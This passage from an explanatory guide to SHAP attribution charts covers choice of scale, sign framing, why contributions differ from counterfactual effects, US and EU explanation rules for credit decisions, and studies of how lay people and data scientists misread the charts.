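Once the factors are chosen, the bars need a unit. Many models that predict a yes-or-no outcome compute their output as a sum in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't. SHAP software often explains this number because the model produces it directly. How much a bar of +1 changes the probability depends on where the probability starts. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 1% to 2.7%, 50% to 73%, and 99% to 99.6%.

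Suppose a fraud model compares a payment with an ordinary one that has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. An unusual address adds 2 to the log-odds and a new card adds 1. Together they raise this payment's chance of being fraudulent to 50%. The table shows the two contributions on five scales.

| Scale | Unusual address | New card | From ordinary payment to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +2 | +1 | −3 to 0 |
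| Odds | × 7.4 | × 2.7 | 1 to 20, up to 1 to 1 |
| Probability | +30 points | +15 points | 5% to 50% |
| Percentile | +12 places | +7 places | 80th to 99th |
| Share of the log-odds difference | 67% | 33% | |

The percentile row uses assumed figures. The ordinary payment scores higher than 80% of all payments, a payment with only the new card higher than 92%, one with only the unusual address higher than 97%, and one with both higher than 99%.

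Probability is the most familiar of these scales, but a designer can't get it by converting the log-odds bars one after another, because the size of each converted bar depends on the order. If the address comes first, it raises the chance from 5% to 27%, and the card then raises the chance to 50%, so the card looks slightly more important. If the card comes first, it adds 7 points and the address adds 38. The software has to calculate the contributions directly on the probability scale, averaging over both orders.

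The starting value needs the same care, because converting the reference group's average log-odds into a probability does not generally give its average risk. If half of the group has a 1% risk and half has a 50% risk, the average risk is 25.5%, but the converted value is about 9%. A chart that labelled the converted value "average risk" would understate the average by about 16 percentage points.

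The scale can also change how factors rank. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explained a model of death risk in both log-odds and probability, and the order of the most important features differed. Log-odds give more weight to factors that affect people whose risk is very low or very high. For example, a factor that raises a risk from 0.1% to 0.7% has a bar about twice as long in log-odds as one that raises it from 50% to 73%. In probability, the second bar is almost 40 times as long as the first. Chen and colleagues say that non-technical collaborators often find probability easier, though they did not test this.

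For rare events, a probability scale can make important differences look trivial. A change from 0.1% to 0.7% is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the risk by seven, which matters to someone choosing which 100 of 10,000 cases to investigate. A percentile suits that task because it shows the case's place in the queue. But it doesn't show how likely the event is, so a case at the 99th percentile may still be low risk in a month with little fraud. Contributions in percentiles also change when other people's scores change, even if the model and the case stay the same.

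Percentage shares are the easiest numbers to read but often the least informative. An applicant with contributions of +30 and +10 points gets shares of 75% and 25%, and so does an applicant with +0.3 and +0.1, whose score is practically average. Shares work even less well when contributions have opposite signs. Contributions of +30 and −28 add up to 2, so the shares are 1,500% and −1,400%. Dropping the signs gives 52% and 48%, but then the reader can't see that the two factors nearly cancel out.

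The bars should at least use the same scale as the score on the screen. Colorado screeners see a score from 1 to 20, and bars in the model's own units would not add up to it. A lender that refuses everyone above 50 points has good reason to show contributions in points, because it uses points to make the decision.

### Positive, negative and protective

In data science, a positive contribution raises the model's output, which is bad when the output is a child's risk score. Zytek and colleagues therefore avoided "positive" and "negative" in Sibyl and used the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". Screeners normally list the two kinds side by side, so the tool also has a two-column view.

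The familiar term "protective factor" can mislead. In one Sibyl example, two past referrals lowered a child's score because the average referred child had more. Calling this protective suggests that being reported twice keeps a child safe. The missing dates of birth raised the same objection. "Lowers the score compared with the average referred child" is clumsier, but it doesn't imply that the factor protects the child.

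Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, tested a different remedy, which is to describe every contribution in terms of the outcome the user wants. A loan chart would then show how each factor changes the chance of approval, so a missed payment would have a negative bar. This changes only the signs, because anything that adds 15 points to the probability of refusal takes 15 off the probability of approval. They found that positive framing made explanations easier to understand, even when the prediction was unfavourable. When they added a phrase to each bar stating its direction, the framing no longer made a difference.

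The welcome outcome is obvious for a loan applicant but less obvious for a fraud analyst, who wants to stop thieves and let honest customers through. A phrase such as "makes fraud more likely, according to the model" can be used without deciding which outcome is welcome. The order of the bars may also matter. Zytek and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that listing protective factors first could lead to different decisions than listing risk factors first, because people give too much weight to whatever is most memorable.

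## Does a large contribution mean that changing the factor would change the result?

The lender's applicant with a missed payment and high debt scores 60 points. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores below 35. The SHAP chart gives the missed payment 26.25 points and the debt 11.25, but neither figure is how much the score would fall without that problem.

| Problem removed | SHAP value | Change in score | New score | Result |
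|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | +26.25 | −40 | 20 | Approved |
| High debt | +11.25 | −30 | 30 | Approved |

Either change would be enough for approval. The applicant can pay off a debt but can't undo a payment missed last year, so anyone who took the chart as advice would start with the factor the applicant can't change. They might also ignore the debt, because subtracting its bar from the score leaves 48.75 points, which is still too many for approval. But clearing the debt would bring the score down to 30.

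The 30 points shrink to 11.25 in two steps. Half of the past applicants also had high debt, so comparing the applicant with all of them, rather than with someone who has low debt, halves the effect to 15. SHAP then averages those 15 points with the 7.5 that the debt adds when it is the first factor known.

Removing both problems would lower the applicant's score by 50 points. Removing only one would lower it by 40, and removing only the other would lower it by 30. These separate effects add up to 70 because each includes the 20 points added for having both problems. A chart whose bars add up to the 50-point total therefore can't show both effects.

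Even the direction of a bar can mislead. The next table shows the small example from Létoffé and colleagues with one number changed. All four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 24.

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 30 | 30 |
| No missed payment | 36 | 0 |

For an applicant with both problems, the missed payment has a SHAP value of +1.5. The expected score rises from 24 to 30 if the missed payment becomes known first, and falls from 33 to 30 if the debt is already known. The bar for the missed payment points towards refusal, but the same applicant would have a worse score, 36, without the missed payment. Nobody would write such a scoring rule on purpose, though a flexible model could learn one from a part of the data with few cases.

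### Changing the score without changing the risk

Changing a factor could change the model's output without making the applicant more likely to repay.

Suppose half of a lender's customers have a savings account with it. Of the account holders, 10% default on their loans, compared with 20% of the other customers. The accounts do nothing to prevent default. Account holders default less often because careful customers are more likely to open an account, and careful customers default 8% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest.

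| | With an account | Without an account |
|---|---|---|
| Careful customers | 87.5% | 25% |
| Other customers | 12.5% | 75% |
| Default rate | 10% | 20% |

A model that uses only account status will predict a 10% risk for customers with an account and 20% for those without, and both predictions are right as group averages. Suppose a customer from the careless group opens an account with £1. The predicted risk falls from 20% to 10%, but the real risk stays at 24%. If every customer without an account did the same, account holders would default at a rate of 15%, and the lender would underprice its loans by using a model that was accurate the year before.

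The advice to open an account worked for the customer, but a social worker who lowered a child's risk score in this way would not have made the child safer. Conversely, free debt counselling might reduce a customer's real chance of default, but the score won't change if no column in the data records it.

A column can get a bar even if it has no connection to the outcome. For example, a model might use the applicant's bank balance on the day of the application. Balances are higher just after payday for reasons unrelated to default, so a good model corrects for this by adding a few points to the risk score of applicants who were recently paid. "Paid this week" then appears on the chart as a reason for a higher score. The chart describes the model accurately, but a loan officer could easily conclude that people who have just been paid are bad borrowers. Statisticians call such a column a suppressor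 because it removes noise from another column.

Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling on causal grounds, but their argument covers only how an entry affects the program's output, not how a savings account affects default.

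### What the impossibility theorem proves

For flexible models, a reader who uses a SHAP chart to decide which way to move a factor may do no better than guessing, even if they only want to change the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, and linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along the path from a comparison case to the explained case. The theorem also requires continuous inputs, such as income, and a "moderately rich" class of models, which roughly means that a model can be altered near one case without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this last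 condition.

Two small models show where the difficulty comes from. Both use only income, and the applicant earns £30,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at £28,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Score at £30,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Score at £32,000 | 30 | 50 |
| Average score of the reference group | 20 | 20 |
| SHAP value of income at £30,000 | +20 | +20 |

The models differ only close to £30,000, where they are mirror images. The reference group has as many people just below that income as just above it, so the two models have the same average score. Since income is the only feature, any complete method has to give it all 20 points in both models, and the charts are identical. But if scores below 35 are approved, an extra £2,000 of income would get the applicant a loan from the lender using model A and raise their score to 50 at the lender using model B.

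The theorem compares a reader's rule with random guessing by adding two success rates. The rule turns any chart into an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a slightly higher income would lower the score. One rate is the rule's worst case on models for which the right answer is yes, and the other is its worst case on models for which the right answer is no. Someone who ignores the chart and tosses a coin is right half the time in both cases, for a total of 100%. Someone who always answers yes scores 100% and 0%, which gives the same total. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any rule based on the chart can fail to beat that total. Every rule has to give the same answer for both of the models above, so it is right about one exactly as often as it is wrong about the other.

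The proof applies to several practical tasks: describing how a model behaves around one case, finding out whether it depends on a feature it shouldn't use, and telling someone how to get a better outcome. Sarpong and Commey cite it against all attribution methods, but it is narrower than their summary of it.

The result is also a worst case, so it doesn't show how often people would go wrong with the models lenders use. Model B is peculiar, and a lender can rule it out by forcing the score never to rise with income, an option in common gradient-boosting software. The reader then knows the direction of income's effect without looking at the chart. They still can't tell whether £2,000 more would be enough, because the score could change sharply or not at all around £30,000 with the same SHAP value. A linear model doesn't have this problem, because a reader who knows the average income can work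 out the coefficient from the SHAP value and use it to calculate the effect of any change.

The theorem also doesn't contradict what a SHAP value does show. In both models, income accounts for the 20-point difference between this applicant and the average, and someone who accepts the theorem can still use SHAP to report that. The theorem concerns continuous inputs, so it doesn't cover the yes-or-no loan example, where the arithmetic alone showed that the bars differ from the effects of changing a factor.

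### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the reader needs to know and then running the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. For the applicant with 60 points, this takes two extra runs, one with low debt and one without the missed payment. For the applicant who earns £30,000, a program could run model A at a series of incomes. If the score falls evenly between £30,000 and £32,000, it drops below 35 just above £31,000. A SHAP calculation for the same model takes more work and doesn't produce that figure.

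It is hard to decide which other factors should change along with the one being tested. An applicant who pays off £5,000 of debt will also have lower monthly repayments and perhaps £5,000 less in savings. A query that changes only the debt column describes a person who can't exist, so the model's prediction may be worthless. The Colorado tool had the same problem with ages and age brackets. Someone who knows the subject has to specify which columns change together. The prediction may also be out of date if the lender has retrained the model by the time the applicant has paid off the debt.

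To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program looks for a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with low debt, you would have been approved". This applicant has two such explanations, and an applicant with 20 features could have hundreds. Most programs return the smallest change, but there is no natural way to compare £3,000 less debt with two more years at the same address. If two changes are about equally small, two nearly identical applicants may get completely different advice.

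A counterfactual also leaves out factors that affected the decision. The sentence about low debt doesn't mention the missed payment, which counted against the applicant and would have come first in a SHAP chart. If the missed payment is a mistake in the records, the applicant needs to know about it, because correcting the record would also lead to approval.

### Causal Shapley values

Another reply keeps the Shapley formula but changes what it means for a feature to be known. The value of a coalition S becomes

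v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where f is the model, X stands for all the features, and x_S is the explained case's values for the features in S. The term "do" means that someone sets these features to their values, instead of merely observing them. The other features then respond according to a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Causal Shapley Values* uses this definition.

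Changing the graph can change the chart even if the model and the data stay the same. Suppose a lender's model starts at 10 points, adds 40 for a missed payment and ignores debt. Half of the past applicants had high debt. Of those with high debt, 40% had missed a payment, compared with 10% of the rest. Overall, 25% had missed a payment, so the average score is 20. An applicant with high debt and a missed payment scores 50.

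| Causal assumption | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High debt makes people miss payments | +27 | +3 |
| Missed payments lead to high debt | +30 | 0 |

In the first row, setting debt to high raises the chance of a missed payment from 25% to 40% and the expected score from 20 to 26. Debt adds those 6 points if it is set before the payment record and nothing if it is set after, which averages to 3. In the second row, setting debt to high has no effect on the payment record, so debt adds nothing in either order.

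Both assumptions fit the percentages in the lender's table, so the lender has to know something more about its customers to tell which row is correct. It may not need the whole graph, since the method can also work from a partial ordering, such as one that puts personal background before finances. But even a partial ordering is a factual claim that an applicant or an auditor could dispute.

A causal Shapley value also doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant acted now. In the first row, debt has 3 points, but paying it off today wouldn't erase last year's missed payment, so the score would stay at 50. The 3 points reflect how debt affects the chance of missing a payment in general. The calculation also explains only the model's score. To find out whether paying off debt prevents default, the lender would need a graph that includes default, and evidence for the arrows.

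### When a counterfactual sounds like advice

Because counterfactuals describe a change and its effect, people may take them for statements about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with 93 people from the UK and Ireland who had to advise a friend on how to raise his salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and owning an office plant.

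One group only answered questions about the factors. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group got the same prediction plus a counterfactual for every factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor predicts a high salary and whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it in the hope of earning more.

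The third group recommended the factors more strongly than either of the others. But the counterfactuals did not make people think that the factors were better predictors than the prediction alone had suggested. This supports the view that the counterfactuals changed beliefs about causes in particular. The effect came from factors such as plants and haircuts. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings for a degree or for the choice between the public and private sector, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

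In a second experiment with 271 people, some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations were not about what causes a higher salary. Among those who read the note, people who saw counterfactuals were no more willing to recommend the factors than people who saw only the prediction.

The note is easy to add, but the experiments tested it under favourable conditions. Participants read it on a separate page and saw a reminder before answering, while a refused applicant might skim one line at the bottom of a letter. The original effect was also fairly small, and the AI system and its explanations were invented. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for topics people know less about than salaries, because people have fewer beliefs of their own to help them resist it. They did not test SHAP charts, so the experiments provide no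 evidence that a lender would avoid the problem by switching from counterfactuals to SHAP.

### The reasons that US lenders have to give

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse an applicant to state the specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* notes that writing that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

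*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of these rules, describes a modest duty. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It must name a factor it used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

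The lender must report what the scoring system used, which is the question SHAP values come closest to answering. The rules don't require the lender to say what would have led to approval. If five factors raised an applicant's score, a letter listing the top four could satisfy the regulation and leave out the only one the applicant could change.

The *Comment* accepts various methods of choosing the reasons and describes two. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the passing mark. For a scorecard that adds up points, both methods amount to ranking factors by marginal SHAP value, each with a different reference group. US rules therefore accepted this kind of ranking long before the term SHAP existed.

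A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor. If the lender uses SHAP values instead, the letter can differ depending on which of the two comparison groups the lender chooses. In the loan example, the people who only just pass have 30 points, a missed payment and low debt.

| Comparison group | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | +26.25 | +11.25 |
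| Applicants who only just passed | 0 | +30 |

The second comparison is more useful to the applicant. Its comparison group differs from the applicant only in debt, so the 30 points are exactly what the applicant would save by paying off the debt. But it assigns no points to the missed payment, and the *Comment* doesn't allow a lender to leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A lender can easily list both factors when there are only two, but with a hundred, the choice of group could decide which four appear. The interpretation offers little help with such models, and the law firm Skadden (2024) observed that it had not changed materially in more than 20 years.

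Related features make the ranking even less certain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly related features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rank the total owed and the monthly repayments in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same must misrepresent some of the models or leave the two features unranked. Chance could therefore decide which of the two appears on the fourth line of the letter. A lender can avoid the problem by treating them as a single reason.

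### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to have guidance on complex models. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), under Circular 2022-03 lenders could not use complex algorithms for credit decisions if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The official sample letter has a checklist of common reasons, but under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), ticking items on it was not enough if they didn't reflect the real reasons for the refusal.

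The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In a notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but it will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* adds that the agency didn't question the documents' content in the notice.

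Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed Regulation B, but the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern this duty. The most important one ends the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that was neutral on paper but hurt one group more than others. An auditor who finds that a postcode stands in for ethnicity may therefore have less use for the finding under this regulation.

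*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) attributes advice about complex algorithms to a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026. The description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the number and date may be wrong, and a lender shouldn't rely on them without checking the official text.

### What an explanation may contain in the EU

EU law is closer to requiring an explanation of what would have changed the result. The EU Court of Justice decided Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer relied on the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

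The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

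The judgment doesn't mention SHAP, and a lender could try to defend a SHAP chart as an account of the principles it applied. But the chart would still lack what the court gave as an example, a statement of how different data would have changed the result. For the applicant with 60 points, the lender could write "with low debt, your score would have been 30 and we would have approved the loan". Under the GDPR, the lender would be explaining its own decision, so it would not have to show that paying off debt makes people more reliable.

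The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds two provisions for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring but not financial fraud detection. Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law doesn't already give them the same right. Article 14 requires that the staff who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard it.

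Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for credit scoring and other listed uses, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the delay did not change the date of Article 86. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part, so it is unclear how much applicants can use the right before December 2027.

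Neither article prescribes a method of explanation. A lender could show its loan officers a SHAP chart to help them interpret scores, as Article 14 requires. But an officer who tells the applicant that paying off the debt would save 11.25 points has misread the chart.

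## How do people without data-science training read these charts?

Many people would make the same mistake as this loan officer. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, ran two online experiments with 546 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants looked at charts for a model that predicts house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the number of rooms, the crime rate and the tax rate. Most could pick out the most important features. But 91% also said which way the price would move if a certain feature increased, which can't be worked out from SHAP values alone.

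### Bar charts, waterfalls and force plots

In the first experiment, 267 participants each saw two houses, with a different type of chart for each. They answered nine questions per house: two about ranking (such as which feature contributed most), four about direction (such as whether a feature had raised or lowered the price) and three about adding up (such as the combined effect of two features). The table shows how often a typical participant would be right, converted from the log-odds that Collaris and colleagues published and averaged over the first and second houses.

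| Chart | Ranking | Direction | Adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Ranking was by far the easiest task with every chart. Two awkward questions lowered the other scores. One was the question that 91% of people got wrong, which counted towards direction. The other asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given value, and many people seem to have missed the word "smallest". On that question, 52% would have been right if any set above that value had counted. Leaving out both questions did not substantially change the comparison between charts.

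On the first house, people did equally well with bar charts and waterfalls. Those who saw a waterfall second did slightly better on direction and adding up, perhaps because they learned something from the first chart. This is disappointing because the waterfall is designed to show how contributions add up to a prediction. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading the extra information may cancel out its benefit.

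People did worse on ranking and adding up with the force plot, took longer over the ranking questions, and rated it less informative. But the gap came from people who saw the force plot first, and those who had already worked with another chart did about as well with it. A fraud analyst who sees the same display all day might therefore get used to it, though the experiment didn't test that.

Some default designs in SHAP software seem odd. The waterfall plot runs from bottom to top, and the force plot puts the contributions that raise the output on the left. For the second experiment, with 279 new participants, the researchers made the waterfall run downwards and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right. Neither redesign clearly improved people's scores. The force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller this time, but the evidence was weak.

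Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively favour bar charts. The case against force plots may depend on the number of features. The model in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* had only five features, and people scored nearly as well with a force plot (38.7) as with a waterfall plot (39.7). With twelve features, many sections of the bar may be too narrow to compare.

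### Conclusions that the chart doesn't support

When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% of participants answered incorrectly. They could say that it would rise, fall or stay the same, or that they couldn't tell. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell. If everyone had guessed at random, only half would have chosen "rise" or "fall".

Common sense about houses may explain many of these answers. As Collaris and colleagues point out, people can expect more crime to mean lower prices without seeing a chart. In a trial run of another experiment with Boston house prices, described in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues found that people tended to interpret names such as "crime rate" instead of the explanation, so they renamed the features F1 to F5. Neither study asked the what-if question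 both with and without real feature names, so it is unclear how many of the 91% relied on the bars.

Common sense may even have given participants the right answer about the model, since a model trained on real prices has probably learned that crime lowers them. But participants who relied on common sense could still believe they got the answer from the chart. That belief becomes a problem when people have no useful intuition about a feature, such as the missing dates of birth in the Colorado child-welfare model.

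People also read too much into global explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation, none of which used SHAP. Almost four in five participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations described models that estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The researchers chose simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, to be certain the explanations were accurate.

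For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them as true or false. For example, a chart of importance weights shows whether glucose is the most important factor, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, because the weights have no signs.

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves open | Correct on settled statements |
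|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | How much the whole model relies on each factor | Whether a factor raises or lowers the risk | 68% |
| Map of two factors | One person's prediction as two factors vary | How important those factors are | 85% |
| Counterfactual | A change that would reverse one prediction | How important the changed factors are | 53% |
| The model itself | The equation or the tree | The combined effect of several factors | 50% |

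People did much worse on the open statements. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Common sense could also have misled people, since most would expect a higher BMI to mean a higher risk of disease.

Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. Counterfactuals were hard to understand and misled the fewest people, which fits the conclusion. But the model itself was just as hard to understand, and people did not do significantly better on its open statement than on those for the importance weights or the map. Participants who scored well on the settled statements also did no worse than others on the open ones. The study gives better evidence that all four kinds of explanation mislead people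 than that clarity is the cause.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 72 for settled statements and 67 for open ones. On settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on open statements about importance weights and about the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't draw one. A manager therefore can't assume that the most confident employee has read the chart correctly.

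### Felt and tested understanding

People often think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who had studied SHAP values. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one.

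Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications with the predicted risk of default for each. Red cells showed features that raised the risk and blue cells showed features that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger SHAP values. After exploring the table, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions for new applicants, and saw their results. They rated their understanding again after each step.

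| Rating given after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without SHAP values | | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP values. The lower ratings were reasonable, since the moderated group got an average of 2.85 questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

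Most people would lower their rating after a poor test result, so the final drop is not surprising. The moderated group's drop after writing an explanation is better evidence of an illusion, because it came before any feedback. The online group spent less time writing, and their ratings hardly changed at that step.

SHAP values were not the main source of the overconfidence, at least among the online participants. They already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only applications and predictions, and a 4 meant that they thought they understood the relative importance of the features. Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without SHAP values, so the results don't show whether the coloured cells helped.

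The test was hard because participants had to work out a whole model from explanations of single cases. Six of them thought aloud as they explored. Some built rules from one or two features, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that increasing a feature's value always moved the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

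All 46 participants in the experiment by Jalali and colleagues had technical training, but they had similar trouble. The 22 who used SHAP charts had to predict which of three price bands the model would choose for two new homes. They were right in 15 of 44 attempts, about the same as guessing. After seeing extra explanations of misclassified homes and other borderline cases, they tried the same two homes again and were right 23 times, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

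They also misjudged how well they were doing. In an earlier task, 15 of the 20 people asked said the first of two cases was harder than the second, but none of the 15 had answered the questions about the second case correctly.

The charts' scales caused some of the errors. SHAP software fits the scale to each chart, so some bars are long even when no feature matters much. Participants who compared bar lengths across charts mistook small contributions for large ones. Jalali and colleagues recommend using the same scale for every case, which is an easy change for developers.

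In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, people who felt they understood the model tended to score higher on the test, but the correlation was only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. So if staff call a chart clear in a survey, that is only weak evidence that they can read it.

### Understanding a biased model

A good explanation should make people trust an unfair model less, although developers often hope that explanations will increase trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested this with a model that approved loans for 24% of men and only 1.4% of women. In the first part of the study, 438 people, most without expertise in machine learning, each saw seven loan decisions explained with one of six designs. Two of the applicants differed only in sex, and the model approved just one.

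The designs included the two SHAP charts and charts from two other tools, LIME and ELI5. All the charts that show contributions used the same numbers, so any differences between their results came from the design. In the table, a higher number means better understanding, more perceived bias or more trust.

| Design | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
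| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 coloured table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Curves showing the effect of changing each feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| If-then rules (Anchors) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), probably because they noticed more bias. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

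Three follow-up experiments support this account. Adding exact contributions to the curves improved people's understanding, and they then saw more bias and trusted the model less. When the researchers replaced the model with a fairer one, trust rose. In the last experiment, two groups saw charts of the same biased model in different designs, which they understood about equally well. The group with the more complicated design noticed less bias and trusted the model more. The effect was small, but it means a lender could make people trust a biased model slightly more just by redesigning the chart.

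The curves scored low for understanding partly because the test asked which feature mattered most. These curves show what happens when a feature changes, so readers can only estimate importance from them indirectly. Perceived bias also reflected more than what people had learned from the chart. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs.

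Self-interest affected trust more than any of the design changes did. People trusted the model much more if they thought it would give them a loan, and somewhat more if they thought it would rightly refuse them. A loan officer has no such stake in the decision, so these trust scores may apply more to customers than to staff.

### Does expertise help?

Data scientists misread these charts too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and the others used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had set up six typical problems for them to find. For one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, so the model treated being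 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed the problem with age. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One ran a separate check on age, saw that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" Another doubted the display and asked whether reading a force plot required "some sort of calipers".

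In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated it about as ready for use, and few said that anything looked suspicious. The more experienced data scientists were misled less often.

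More recent evidence suggests that experts and beginners go wrong in different ways. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert data scientists with 11 novices. Both groups explored a model of who survived the Titanic, with SHAP charts and a tutorial, then answered ten questions using SHAP or any other method. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. With such small groups, the gap could easily be due to chance, but the experts showed no large advantage.

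The novices studied all the charts closely and went back to them before answering, but they treated SHAP as the truth about the model and rarely checked it in other ways. The experts looked closely at one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. They were more sceptical, and one asked whether a SHAP value was a slope, which a reader needs to know before answering a what-if question. However, several experts blamed SHAP for faults that lay in the data or the model. Naqvi and colleagues see risks in both approaches.

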